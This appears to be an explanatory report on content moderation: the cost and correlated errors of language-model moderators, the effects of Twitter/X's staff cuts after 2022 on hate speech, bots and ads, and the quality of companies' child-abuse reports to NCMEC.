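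A platform can afford to check many more posts with a language model than with human reviewers. At Zefr's rates, a reviewer cost about 65 cents a video and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite about 2 cents. If the same rates applied to the hypothetical platform, checking every flag would cost about $123,000 a day with people and $3,500 with the model. A company that currently lets a crude classifier remove posts unchecked could have a language model check each flagged post first, and make fewer mistakes without hiring anyone.

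Reddit's logs contain examples of how crude older automation can be. A filter meant to catch discussion of transgender topics removed a comment because "entrenched" contains the letters "tren". Another removed a remark about body fat from a user who called himself a "europoor". Almost half of the disputed cases involved a bot. In 93% of the disputes that began with a bot and ended with a person, the bot removed the comment and the person restored it. These bots mostly matched keywords, and today's language models should avoid many such errors.

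Human decisions are inconsistent too. Alipour and colleagues found that one in seven moderation cases was disputed, and Pinterest's results imply that a single reviewer makes noticeably more mistakes than three reviewers voting together. Users can fairly complain if a tired reviewer judges their post inattentively at the end of a shift. A model doesn't get tired, and with fixed settings it will usually make the same decision about identical posts. It can also work in languages for which a platform has never employed a reviewer, where even a mediocre model may be better than nothing.

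The strongest moral argument for automation is that it may protect human reviewers. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* reports a survey in which 34% of moderators said their work exposed them to child sexual abuse material. More than a quarter had daily exposure to content they found distressing. They had significantly more psychological distress and secondary trauma (trauma symptoms that come from witnessing other people's suffering) than moderators with less frequent exposure, though general wellbeing didn't differ significantly. The survey had fewer than 150 usable responses for this comparison and was conducted at a single point in time, so it can't prove that exposure caused the distress. Moderators who are already struggling may find more of what they see distressing. But the results are consistent with daily exposure being harmful, and a platform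 that can spare people such material without leaving more of it online has good reason to do so.

Automation won't remove all of this exposure, because people still have to label the worst material for training and testing. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes how some of the burden also moves to the people who test AI models by provoking them into producing harmful content. Still, far fewer people need to look at such material when software handles most of it.

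### What average accuracy leaves out

Two systems with the same accuracy can make opposite mistakes. In tests reported in *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for AI moderators, gpt-5.4-mini missed nearly a fifth of harmful content, while a small Llama model tended to flag everything. A company can measure these tendencies and adjust for them, but errors that different systems share are harder to deal with.

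Suppose reviewers miss one in ten threats written in a certain slang, and an abuser sends three such threats to the same victim. If each post goes to a different reviewer and their mistakes are independent, all three threats will stay up one time in a thousand. Now suppose a model also misses one in ten. Every copy of the model has the same weaknesses, so if it misses the first threat it will probably miss the other two, and all three could stay up almost one time in ten. An abuser who finds wording that the model misses can also keep using it.

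An obvious remedy is to have different models check one another, but their errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer and also between more accurate models, so the problem may grow as models improve. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten models that judge other systems' answers and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent judges. If there are n judges and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, they provide about as much information as

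n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With ten judges and a correlation of 0.21, that is 10 ÷ 2.89, or about 3.5, which matches the paper's estimate. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the figure above 1 ÷ 0.21, or about 4.8.

Other researchers have found even less independence among models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models was worth about two independent votes and did no better than its best member. In a test of legal knowledge, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

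These three studies didn't test content moderation, but Pinterest's results are similar. A majority vote of three model answers scored below the best single model in both policy areas, whereas three reviewers did clearly better than one. Reviewers' mistakes aren't fully independent either. One advantage of a model's shared error is that, once someone discovers it, a single change to the model's instructions can correct every copy at once.

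Some platforms could let the model decide easy posts and send doubtful ones to reviewers. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) found that predicting when a model is likely to be wrong, and passing those cases to people, improved the balance between accuracy and cost. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested two models that return a choice or a probability instead of written text. In several tests, one model's confidence was useful for selecting posts for review, although a confidence of 80% didn't consistently mean that it was right 80% of the time. The other model's confidence was less useful for finding its mistakes. A model can also be wrong when its confidence is high, so random checks are needed to find those errors.

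### Rule changes and the supply of labels

A model that is accurate under one set of rules may not be accurate under the next. An older classifier may need retraining, but Mazzoni and Failla point out that a language model can receive the new rule as text, which could reduce weeks of work to hours. This is an advantage when a platform has to respond to an election or a war.

The platform still needs to check that the model applies the new rule as intended. Pinterest tests its model on its expert-labelled reference set when the rules change, and again when a supplier updates the model, because recall differed by as much as 18 points between models in one policy area. A model may need examples as well as written rules. One of the models that Mazzoni and Failla tested generally chose the correct rule more often when it could also see how moderators had decided similar cases. After a rule changes,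 people have to decide some cases under it before a model can be given such examples.

Checking a model also requires human labels, which all four tests in the table used as the correct answers. If a platform let a model label its own test set, the model would appear perfect.

Pinterest sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers and regularly renews its expert-labelled examples. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate models are and which mistakes they share. This takes far fewer people than reviewing every flag, but they need to know the policy well. On Reddit, moderators who reversed a colleague's decision had served an average of 51 days longer than that colleague. A company that lays off its reviewers also loses people who could have become its experts, and the experts it keeps may lose their skill if they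 seldom judge real cases.

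## Twitter/X after October 2022: staffing, enforcement and measured abuse

Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022 and later renamed it X. At first, the company kept most of its reviewers but lost most of the people who built and ran the systems around them. In June 2023 Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, sent X a legal notice asking how it enforced its rules against hate. X had previously given only estimates of its cuts, but now it had to say which jobs had gone. The regulator's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* (January 2024) summarises X's answers.

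### Who left

| Staff worldwide | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |
| Reviewers on Twitter's payroll | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Reviewers working for contractors | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |

Most of the people in the total were reviewers employed by contractors, and most of them stayed, so the 30% cut fell more heavily on other staff. If the total includes every reviewer, as it appears to, the company cut its reviewers by 13%, from 2,720 to 2,356, and everyone else by 63%, from 1,342 to 493. The second group included engineers and about a thousand people whose jobs the table doesn't identify, probably including investigators, analysts and the people who wrote the rules.

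Twitter kept its reviewers, who could go on deciding cases much as before, but it lost four fifths of its safety engineers, leaving far fewer people to retrain the classifiers or respond to a new kind of spam. In December 2022 the company said it was relying more on automation. That is a defensible plan for a company that wants fewer reviewers, but it is much harder to defend when the company has kept its reviewers and lost most of the engineers who maintain the automated systems.

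Twitter also cut ties with outside organisations. In December 2022 it disbanded its Trust and Safety Council, a group of organisations that advised it on moderation. It also lost all its public policy staff in Australia. X told the regulator that it had not formally engaged with any First Nations organisation from then until May 2023, although it had worked with many in earlier years. A change in the rules or the users would not explain this, so it is one of the clearest effects of losing staff in this case.

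Later reports suggested even deeper cuts. In September 2023, Techdirt's *It Feels Like The Only Reason ExTwitter Still Has A Trust And Safety Team...* relayed a Business Insider article in which people familiar with the company said that a trust and safety team of about 230 had shrunk to about 20 full-time employees and no longer had an official leader. X had reported a much larger number for May, 2,849, presumably because it counted contractors and staff elsewhere in the company, while the insiders counted only employees on one team. But one insider said the 20 mainly did moderation, and X had reported 51 reviewers of its own in May, so some of those reviewers may have left over the summer.

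### Slower answers, and more suspensions

X also told the regulator that its median response time to reports of hate rose from 10 hours to 12 for posts and from 16 hours to 28 for direct messages. The delay in direct messages is especially important because X relied solely on user reports to find hate there.

A 13% cut in reviewers can slow responses by much more than 13%, because the queue keeps growing while reports arrive faster than reviewers clear them. The number of reports may also have risen, and X may have chosen to handle public posts first, which would be reasonable because many more people see them.

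The share of those Australian reports that X upheld hardly changed, going from 0.86% before the purchase to 0.75% afterwards. If the remaining reviewers had become far more lenient, the share would probably have fallen further, assuming people went on reporting the same kinds of posts. More strikingly, Twitter rejected more than 99% of these reports even with its full staff.

The regulator also asked about tools. In May 2023 X had no software designed to detect pile-ons, in which many accounts attack one person at once, and it didn't block links to websites dedicated to harmful content. It had no full-time staff working specifically on hateful conduct, though broader teams covered the subject. These gaps are serious, but the regulator's summary doesn't show whether Twitter had such tools or staff before the purchase, so it isn't evidence that the company lost them.

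X seems to have cut its remaining reviewers by nearly half after the first layoffs. Its *DSA Transparency Report* for April to September, evidently of 2024, lists 1,275 people in content moderation, down from 2,356 in May 2023. X describes the 1,275 as working on cases from across the world, so the two figures are roughly comparable.

English was the main language of 1,117 of the 1,275 reviewers. X listed 69 people for German, 67 for French, 15 for Spanish, 5 for Portuguese and one for Italian, plus some who spoke these as a second language. It listed nobody for Dutch, but its reviewers restricted nearly 10,000 posts from the Netherlands as hateful after user reports. Unless most of those posts were in English, the reviewers were presumably working from translations. About a third of the reviewers had been in their role for less than a year. The figures for length of service add up to 1,329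 people, 54 more than the 1,275 total.

X's account suspensions rose while its staff shrank. It suspended nearly 5.3 million accounts in the first half of 2024, compared with 1.6 million in a similar period of 2022, according to The Washington Times (2024). It also removed or labelled about 10.7 million posts, Digiday reported. Users filed 224 million reports in those six months, including nearly 67 million about hateful conduct, according to Fortune (2024).

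These suspensions are fair evidence against the claim that X stopped enforcing its rules. But the higher count may only mean that more spammers came, and it doesn't show how much work people did. X's *TERREG Report 2025* (2025) states that technology flags the vast majority of the accounts the company suspends for affiliation with violent entities. Outsiders can't check X's newest EU figures, for the second half of 2025, against the public database.

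### Hate speech

Academics have measured abuse on Twitter without using the company's categories. For *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots*, Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) started with words typical of hateful communities on Reddit. Three people rated the words, and 49 were hateful enough to keep. The researchers then collected tweets containing those words from five random five-minute periods on each day of 2022. Because tweets containing these words aren't always hateful, they used Perspective, Google's software for scoring abusive language, to discard tweets that didn't seem toxic and those that were mainly pornographic. For comparison, they collected tweets containing "thing", a word people use about equally often regardless of events on Twitter.

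Hateful tweets rose sharply after the purchase, while the "thing" tweets remained stable. The researchers also followed 195 users who had posted hateful tweets in October or November, and found that the hateful share of their tweets quadrupled immediately after the purchase. The way these users were chosen weakens the second result. If hateful posting rose in November for any reason, most of them would have entered the sample because of a November tweet, and their November figures would be high partly because of that selection.

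An initial spike could have been trolls testing the new owner for a few weeks. *X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, extended the measurements to 9 June 2023, about when Musk stepped down as chief executive. The researchers dropped one common insult that often wasn't aimed at any group. They checked 100 of the posts that passed their filters and judged 91 clearly harmful.

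The average weekly number of hateful posts was 50% higher after the purchase than before, while ordinary posts rose by 8%. Without the worst week, when transphobic posts surged during a boycott of Bud Light, the increase was still 44%. Posts with transphobic slurs rose by 260%, those with racist slurs by 42% and those with homophobic slurs by about 30%. The method finds only open abuse in English, the language of 31% of posts on X, and would miss coded language that extremists use to avoid detection.

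Musk and X disputed that more hateful posts meant more harm. Musk wrote in December 2022 that the number of views hate speech received was continuing to decline. The company later said it would leave more hateful posts up but show them to fewer people, an approach it called "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach". Outsiders have no view counts from before the purchase, so Hickey and colleagues used likes as a substitute. The correlation between likes and views was 0.61 in posts from 2023, for which they had both figures.

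Weekly likes on hateful posts rose by 70%, which doesn't fit X's claim. Most of the increase came from a rise in the number of hateful posts. Average likes per hateful post rose from 2.4 to 2.7, a difference of borderline statistical significance, but should have fallen if X had been hiding these posts effectively. The comparison with ordinary posts is less reliable because the paper puts the rise in their weekly likes at 4% in one place and 24% in another, while its averages imply 32%. The data end soon after X set out its policy on reach in 2023, so the study can't show how well the policy worked later.

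### Bots

Fake and automated accounts are a better test of the effects of losing staff than hate speech is. A rise in hate speech after the purchase might simply reflect what Musk was willing to allow. But before buying Twitter he had promised to "defeat the spam bots or die trying", so a rise in bots would be a failure by his own standard.

In their first study, Hickey and colleagues used Botometer, software that estimates how likely an account is to be automated. Scores rose for most kinds of bot but fell for "astroturf" accounts, which fake popular support for a politician. The researchers considered the loss of staff who removed bots a likely explanation for the rise. But they calculated every score after the purchase, so any bots that Twitter had already banned were missing from the earlier group. The average score would also rise if people left the platform, even with no new bots.

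In the follow-up study, Hickey and colleagues looked for accounts that acted together suspiciously often, for example by posting the same hashtags in the same order or repeatedly sharing the same posts. The activity of these accounts didn't change significantly after the purchase. Botometer scores were higher in a random sample of 100 accounts from after the purchase than in 100 from before, but not when the researchers gave more weight to accounts that posted more. Posts with tags for cryptocurrencies and shares, which spammers favour, had been declining before the purchase and increased afterwards.

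On this evidence, Musk did not reduce the number of bots, though it is less certain that the number grew. The company had made bots a priority, so it probably failed because it was short of people who could do the work. The problem may also just have been hard, since Twitter had been fighting bots for years with its full staff.

### Advertising

Twitter lets users post pornography but bars advertisers from promoting it. Vekaria, Shafiq and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy*, tested enforcement of this rule using a random 1% of all tweets from July to December 2022, a period that includes the purchase. They used each tweet's data, which named the tool that posted it, to identify about 35,000 tweets from Twitter's advertising tools. They scored the text with Perspective, manually reviewed the ads it marked as sexual, and checked two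 weeks later which were still up.

About 38% of the ads broke the rule. Within two weeks, either Twitter or the advertiser had removed roughly 63% of those. The removal rate varied widely by language: 24% for Arabic, 21% for Indonesian and 3% for Japanese, the second most common language among the ads. The paper's counts imply a rate of around 70% or more for English.

Nearly two thirds of the sexual ads that stayed up consisted of a full stop followed by a list of sexual words. Twitter removed many ads with the same pattern but left others up. One advertiser used 49 usernames. An engineer could write a rule to catch such a simple pattern, and X says in its EU report that it uses rules of this kind to react quickly to new violations. The researchers don't say how many of the missed ads date from after the layoffs, so it isn't clear whether the loss of engineers contributed.

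Daily ad removals rose after the mass departures, though one might expect them to fall. On an average day, 28% of all ads disappeared within two weeks. From mid-November 2022, within weeks of the departures, the average was 44%.

The rise in removals doesn't prove that enforcement improved, because more ads may have broken the rules. If Twitter always caught 60% of the ads that broke its rules, it would remove 24 of every 100 ads when 40 broke them and 42 when 70 did. Vekaria and colleagues also found more ads with dangerous links from December, which they think is likely to reflect Musk's decision to restore suspended accounts. Still, the removals are evidence against a sudden collapse in enforcement. The existing software evidently kept removing ads after many of the people responsible for it had left.

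### How well the old team enforced its rules

All these comparisons use Twitter before October 2022 as their baseline, but a study of a single day suggests that its enforcement against hate was already poor. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) used a collection of all 375 million public tweets from the 24 hours beginning on 21 September 2022, five weeks before the purchase. Software had saved each tweet about ten minutes after it was posted, so the collection includes tweets that Twitter later deleted. Studies limited to what is still online miss those tweets, which is their main weakness.

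The researchers drew samples of 540,000 tweets, most of them in eight languages. Three trained native speakers judged each tweet by Twitter's rules at the time. On average across the languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, or about 225,000 original tweets a day. About 11,000 of these were violent. Five months later, the researchers checked which of the sampled tweets were still up.

Eighty percent of the hateful tweets remained online. Even the other 20% overstates Twitter's enforcement, because users also delete their own tweets. A better measure is how much more often hateful tweets disappeared than harmless ones. The difference was at most about three percentage points, and in most estimates it could not be distinguished from zero. Twitter suspended only 8.4% of the users who had posted hate. Violent hate was no more likely to disappear than other hate, and popular hateful tweets were,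 if anything, less likely to disappear than obscure ones.

Twitter did much better with other violations. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than harmless tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. The company could evidently find and remove rule-breaking posts of kinds that software recognises easily, or that the company cared more about.

Tonneau and colleagues argue that most of the blame belongs to Twitter's old team, although Musk owned the company for most of the five months. The old team remained in place for roughly the first month after the tweets appeared, and even the most obvious violent hate didn't come down promptly in that time. Leaving out accounts that Musk later restored didn't change the results. An earlier study found that only 3.6% of hateful English tweets were gone after a month in 2020, well before anyone expected Musk to buy the company.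 Tonneau and colleagues' tweets came from a single day, which is a small sample, but the two results are consistent.

This limits how much of the later rise in hate the layoffs can explain. Suppose users post 100 hateful tweets in a week and 20 eventually disappear, as in September 2022. If Twitter stopped removing hate and nobody deleted their own tweets, 100 would remain instead of 80, an increase of 25%. The 2025 follow-up found an increase of 50%, which would take the total from 80 to 120. Even if none disappeared, users would have had to write at least 20% more hateful tweets to reach that total. The calculation is rough because the two studies define hate differently, but it errs toward overstating the layoffs' effect. If enforcement accounted only for the three-point difference between the shares of hateful and harmless tweets that disappeared, ending it would have added about 4%.

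Moderation can also affect what people write. Users who expect to be suspended may hold back, and suspended users can't post from their old accounts. A visible mass layoff could therefore encourage abuse even if the staff who left had removed very little of it. But users would be reacting to the news of the layoffs, and Musk's public promises of less moderation might have encouraged them just as much.

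### What better enforcement would cost

Tonneau and colleagues also asked whether Twitter could have done better at a reasonable price. They first tested full automation, in which software removes everything it classifies as hateful. No model did this well in any of the eight languages. GPT-5.1, given no examples, found much of the hate but also flagged a great many harmless tweets. Fewer than three in every thousand tweets were hateful, so even a low error rate on harmless tweets produces many false flags, as on the hypothetical platform described at the beginning. Many of the wrongly flagged tweets were crude or aggressive but attacked no protected group, and others quoted hate to criticise it.

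The software was much better at ranking tweets by how hateful they seemed than at deciding whether each one was hateful. About half of all hateful tweets scored in the top 3.2%. This makes the software useful for choosing which tweets people should review, so the researchers simulated a system in which software ranks tweets by how hateful they seem and how much attention they get in their first ten minutes, and people review them from the top down.

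With the number of reviewers X reported in November 2023, this arrangement would have prevented about a quarter of users' exposure to hate, on average across six languages. Exposure would have fallen meaningfully in English, French and German, but almost not at all in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

Twitter would have to hire many more people to prevent 80% of exposure. Assuming a wage of $20 an hour, adjusted for local prices, the researchers estimated that moderating English would cost 1.3% of annual revenue, or about $66 million based on Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion. German would cost about $21 million. All eight languages would cost 7.9% of revenue, or about $400 million, partly because Arabic would require at least ten times as many reviewers as German for a similar result.

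The researchers compare these sums with the largest possible fines. Britain's Online Safety Act allows penalties of up to 10% of global turnover, and the German law in force in 2022 allowed up to €50 million. They conclude that Twitter could afford far better enforcement and chose to spend its money elsewhere. Their case is good for English and German but less convincing for all eight languages, because 7.9% of revenue is a lot to spend on one kind of abuse and the estimate isn't significantly below the 10% limit. A maximum fine is also a poor guide to what a company expects to pay. The German law didn't seem to help while it was in force, since hateful tweets in German were no more likely to disappear than those in other languages.

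Some assumptions make the estimate too high, because the researchers assumed a slower and more careful review than platforms probably use. Others make it too low, because they cover only text and include only the cost of reviewers' time. The estimate leaves out the people who build the ranking software and keep it working as language changes, whose jobs Twitter cut most.

### Lost staff or changed policy

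Musk laid off staff, relaxed the rules and restored banned accounts within a few months. Twitter dropped its policy on COVID-19 misinformation in 2022, and in April 2023 it removed protections for transgender people from its hateful conduct rules. The United States also held an election in November 2022. Some users left for rivals such as Mastodon, and those who stayed may have been more tolerant of abuse or more inclined to post it. Hickey and colleagues say in both papers that they can't separate these causes.

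The timing is evidence against the layoffs being the main cause of the rise in hate. The follow-up study found that hate had already started to increase just before the purchase, and so before the layoffs, and suggests that users may have been anticipating looser rules. Transphobic abuse also rose far more than other kinds. Politics and policy explain this difference more easily than a shortage of staff does, because losing engineers should weaken detection of all slurs about equally.

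Restoring banned accounts probably had some effect on abuse. X told the Australian regulator that it had reinstated 6,103 accounts between November 2022 and May 2023, a figure the regulator understood to cover Australia alone. Press reports put the worldwide number above 62,000. Only 194 of the 6,103 had been banned for hateful conduct, so the amnesty may have increased spam and scams more than hate. X gave the reinstated accounts no extra scrutiny. Julie Inman Grant, the Commissioner, called the combination of returning offenders and departing staff a "perfect storm". Each change makes the other worse, because a company that lets thousands of past offenders return needs more people to watch them.

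In its risk assessment, X (2025) defended its safety measures as proportional to its capacity and designed to avoid unnecessary restrictions, with special attention to freedom of expression. The company also says that people still supervise its software. According to its EU report, reviewers check a sample of decisions before any new automated rule goes live, and engineers investigate if the number of removals or successful appeals changes suddenly. This procedure is sensible, but the company gives no figures for how many engineers remained to carry it out.

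The EU report supports X on one point: most of the hate that stays on the platform in Germany is there because of policy. In six months, X restricted the reach of about 52,800 posts in Germany for hateful conduct, nearly three quarters of them automatically, but removed fewer than 500. It removed about 33,800 German posts for violent speech in the same period. A company that can remove that many violent posts could remove more hateful ones if it wanted to, so hiring reviewers wouldn't change the outcome unless the rules changed too.

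X also responded quickly to legal complaints. The DSA lets people in the EU notify a platform of content they believe is illegal. X handled such notices from Germany about illegal or harmful speech in a median of 1.1 hours, and removed or blocked the content in about half of the cases. In Australia in 2023, it handled ordinary hate reports in a median of 12 hours and upheld fewer than 1% of them. The two kinds of complaint differ too much to compare directly, but X, with fewer reviewers, seems to have prioritized the complaints it was legally required to answer.

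Staff losses explain the slower replies to hate reports better than looser rules do, because looser rules should make reports quicker to close, as fewer need action. Staff losses could also explain the failure to reduce bots, since management wanted fewer of them, although the measurements are weaker. X's dealings with the regulator also suggest that it had lost people who knew the answers. Even after two extensions, several of its replies were incorrect, irrelevant or missing important information, and the regulator formally found that X had failed to comply. X may have been uncooperative, as it was also contesting a fine over an earlier notice about child sexual abuse material. But it later corrected some of the omissions, which suggests that at least some of the information existed and nobody had found it in time.

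## Child-abuse reports and image abuse: where a person in the chain matters

A hate speech report usually ends when the platform decides whether to remove the post, but a report of child sexual abuse material has to go further because the child may still be in danger and the police have to find them. People handle these reports at several stages, and removing the person at one stage can shift work to someone else or prevent an investigation from starting.

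### From detection to rescue

Platforms find known images by matching hashes against lists that depend on human review. Analysts at the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house, review an image or video at least three times before adding its hash to the list that companies use, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. By the end of 2025, NCMEC had shared more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies.

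Classifiers are used to find new images, which are often more urgent because they may show abuse that is still going on, while known images may be decades old. Thorn, a nonprofit that supplies detection software, says its product Safer flagged more than 3.8 million files as suspected new abuse material in 2025 and matched nearly 1.5 million known ones. The suspected files are predictions, and some will be wrong.

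American law doesn't require companies to search for child sexual abuse material, but they must report it to NCMEC once they know of it. Under the REPORT Act of 2024, they must also report child sex trafficking and online enticement, in which someone contacts a child online intending to commit a sexual offence. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, more than three quarters of them from five companies. Its staff and software pick out files that are new to NCMEC, label them by the child's apparent age and the kind of abuse, and try to establish where the offence took place. They marked more than 53,000 reports as urgent. About 77% of reports concerned uploads from outside the United States, and NCMEC passes those to police abroad.

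American reports go to agencies including regional police units called Internet Crimes Against Children task forces. Typically an officer opens the file, finds out from an internet provider who was using the connection, and applies for a warrant to search the suspect's accounts or home. If the platform's report contains no IP address or other clue to location, the case may go no further.

### Whether anyone had opened the file

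It can matter in court whether an employee looked at a file before the company reported it. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. Under the private search doctrine, police don't need a warrant to examine what a private party has already examined and handed over. Courts disagree about whether this applies when only software has examined the file.

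The best-known case began in June 2015, when Google's software matched four of Luke Wilson's email attachments to images that Google employees had earlier classified as child abuse. The system reported the attachments automatically, and nobody at Google or NCMEC opened them. A San Diego agent opened them without a warrant, then described them in detail to obtain warrants for Wilson's email account and home. Officers found a drive with thousands of abuse images, and a court sentenced Wilson to 11 years in prison.

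The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, threw out the conviction. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Judge Marsha Berzon gave two main reasons. First, the agent learned what the images showed, whereas Google's report had given only their category. Second, the agent opened attachments that no one at Google had opened. Google's employees had at most seen copies, and the government hadn't proved that those copies were exact. In the court's view, even an exact copy in someone else's possession wouldn't have reduced Wilson's right to privacy in the attachments.

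The ruling still lets companies report files automatically, without employees viewing them. But police in the Ninth Circuit need a warrant to open a file that nobody at the company has viewed, and the San Diego task force now gets one in such cases. The agent might have obtained one in 2015 by describing Google's match and the category, which the application left out. When a platform stops having employees open these files, it saves them a little time, but investigators then have to apply for a warrant and wait for it before they can see how serious a file is.

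Federal appeals courts are now split three to three. The Second and Fourth Circuits agree with the Ninth, while the Fifth and Sixth disagree. The Eleventh joined the Fifth and Sixth in July 2026 in United States v. Brillhart, which the legal blog post *CA11* quotes at length. The court reasoned that Google had only used a computer to save one person from having to confirm what another had already concluded. The Second and Fourth Circuits ruled against the police but still let prosecutors use the evidence, as Independent Women's *What Google Finds the Government Sees* (2026) notes, the Second because the police had acted in good faith. The good-faith argument may not work for later searches, now that police in those regions know the rule.

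The Eleventh Circuit's argument holds for exact copies. It relied on testimony that two files with the same hash are the same file, which is true of cryptographic hashes for all practical purposes. But perceptual hashes also match files that only look alike. In a Wisconsin case, nobody at Snapchat or NCMEC viewed the video that led to Michael Gasper's prosecution, and NCMEC confirmed it by a match to "visually similar files", according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly awaited decision SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026). Wisconsin's supreme court nevertheless sided with the police in January 2026. Gasper appealed to the US Supreme Court, which scheduled the petition for its conference on 28 September, according to the court's docket for *Michael Joseph Gasper, Petitioner v. Wisconsin* (2026).

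The argument is even weaker for classifiers, because when a classifier flags a new image, no employee has seen the image or a copy of it, so the computer has no earlier human judgement to repeat. As platforms rely more on classifiers, having an employee view the file may become more valuable to the police, even in regions where courts accept hash matches.

### A million false alarms at Amazon

Amazon's 2025 scan for known abuse images produced mostly false positives, although courts that side with the police have stressed the "near-perfect accuracy" of hash matching. The company scanned data from the public web before using it to train AI models, and removed and reported 1,098,047 suspected cases. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 of them, and Amazon (2026), in a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, put the share of false positives at 99.60%.

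The cause was a deliberately loose threshold. A spokesperson said in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026) that the company preferred to report too much rather than miss something. This is understandable, since companies face fines for knowingly failing to report, while the burden of false reports falls mostly on NCMEC and the police. Google may use a much stricter threshold, so this doesn't show that its matches are unreliable.

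At one minute per file, checking every match before reporting it would have taken about 18,300 hours, or a year's work for 12 people reviewing six hours a day. Without those reviewers, NCMEC received more than a million useless reports. None of them identified a suspect or a location either, because Amazon had designed the system not to keep such information, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*. Amazon has since retracted the false reports and now has people confirm matches from the public web before it reports them. The system's design was at fault, not any known layoff, but this case is the clearest available measurement of what can happen without human reviewers.

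It also distorts the national figures. NCMEC says more than 10% of companies' reports in 2025 lacked enough information to establish where the offence took place. That is at least 2.1 million reports, and Amazon's alone could account for about half of them.

### Meta's tips about conversations

Meta sent NCMEC nearly 11 million reports in 2025, more than half of the total. Complaints about Meta's reports mostly concern conversations rather than images. There is no hash list for conversations between adults and children, so software has to infer who is talking and what they want. NCMEC found problems with the quality and consistency of nearly 1.2 million of Meta's reports about enticement and trafficking, and police couldn't pursue many of them.

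Investigators closed 28% of Facebook's reports and 36% of Instagram's because there was too little information to open a case, according to The Washington Times (2026). The article doesn't make clear whether these shares refer to all reports or only to those about enticement and trafficking. Investigators had spent time on each report before closing it.

One of the complaints concerned a classifier that predicts users' ages. Suppose an account holder claims to be 19 and the classifier predicts 14. If an adult has a sexual conversation with that account, Meta may report it as enticement. An investigator then has to persuade a judge that the user is probably a child, and a prediction from unexplained software is weak evidence. In its reply to Grassley, Meta (2026) acknowledged police feedback that its reports didn't contain enough information to obtain subpoenas or search warrants for the company's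 own records. NCMEC also complained that some of the users classified as children were adults.

Meta responded in March 2025 by explaining the technology in its reports and including at least 30 messages from each reported conversation, in case the user had mentioned their age. In December it began labelling reports in which only the classifier suggested that a child was involved. These changes should help investigators set priorities, but they don't make the classifier more accurate, and someone still has to read the messages.

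Meta had reasonable answers to some of the other criticism. It said the REPORT Act had contributed to a surge in enticement reports, and NCMEC's figures support this, showing that such reports from all sources rose 158% in 2025. Meta and NCMEC also agreed on a separate category for less serious sexual conversations so that NCMEC wouldn't send them straight to the task forces, but a coding error at NCMEC sent them there anyway. By Meta's account, fixing the error cut the number of reports the task forces received about matters other than abuse images by about 45%. Some of the junk that investigators blamed on Meta was therefore probably NCMEC's fault, at least between September 2025, when the category was introduced, and January 2026, when Meta found the error.

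Meta's letter suggests that it still had people who could repair the system. A dedicated manager and team had made more than 100 technical changes since May 2024. But Meta seems to have lacked a reliable way to notice bad reports before sending them. NCMEC had to tell Meta in October 2025 that some reports contained gore unrelated to child abuse, which Meta traced to a fault in how it bundled files. Anyone reading a modest random sample of outgoing reports would probably have spotted the problem. Meta's 2026 plan keeps people involved in reports to the police, but how useful they are will depend on whether they read the evidence or only approve what the software has assembled.

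### Complaints that companies left unanswered

In April 2026, Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to eight companies about NCMEC's complaints. By August, NCMEC said all eight had significantly improved, according to the committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*.

| Company | Reports in 2025 | A main complaint | Change reported by August 2026 |
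|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly 11 million | Weak reports on enticement and trafficking | More context for police |
| TikTok | 3.6 million | Material unrelated to child abuse | Much less of it |
| Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million | No suspect or location | People check web matches before reporting |
| Snapchat | 752,000 | Too little substance in reports about chats | More chat history |
| Discord | 490,000 | Missing account and location details | Details included or available to police |
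| xAI | 135,000 | More than 90% unusable at first | Old reports resubmitted with user details |
| Grindr | 111,000 | Location in only 4% | Location included more often |
| Roblox | 65,000 | Child victims not identified | Better identification and staff training |

TikTok had told NCMEC that it was working on other priorities and couldn't say when it would stop sending irrelevant material. Grindr's reports had got worse, with the share that included a location falling from 35% in 2024 to 4% in 2025, and NCMEC described the company as generally unresponsive. Both companies improved within about four months of a senator's letter, although the Committee's summary doesn't give a new figure for the share of reports that police can use. A letter wouldn't have fixed a staff shortage unless it persuaded the companies to hire or reassign people, so management's priorities are the simpler explanation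 for the earlier problems.

These cases also show why a platform needs people who answer outsiders. Adding an IP address to a report is a small engineering job, but someone at the company first has to read NCMEC's complaint, understand why it matters, and have enough authority to get an engineer to make the change.

### X and the images it should have recognised

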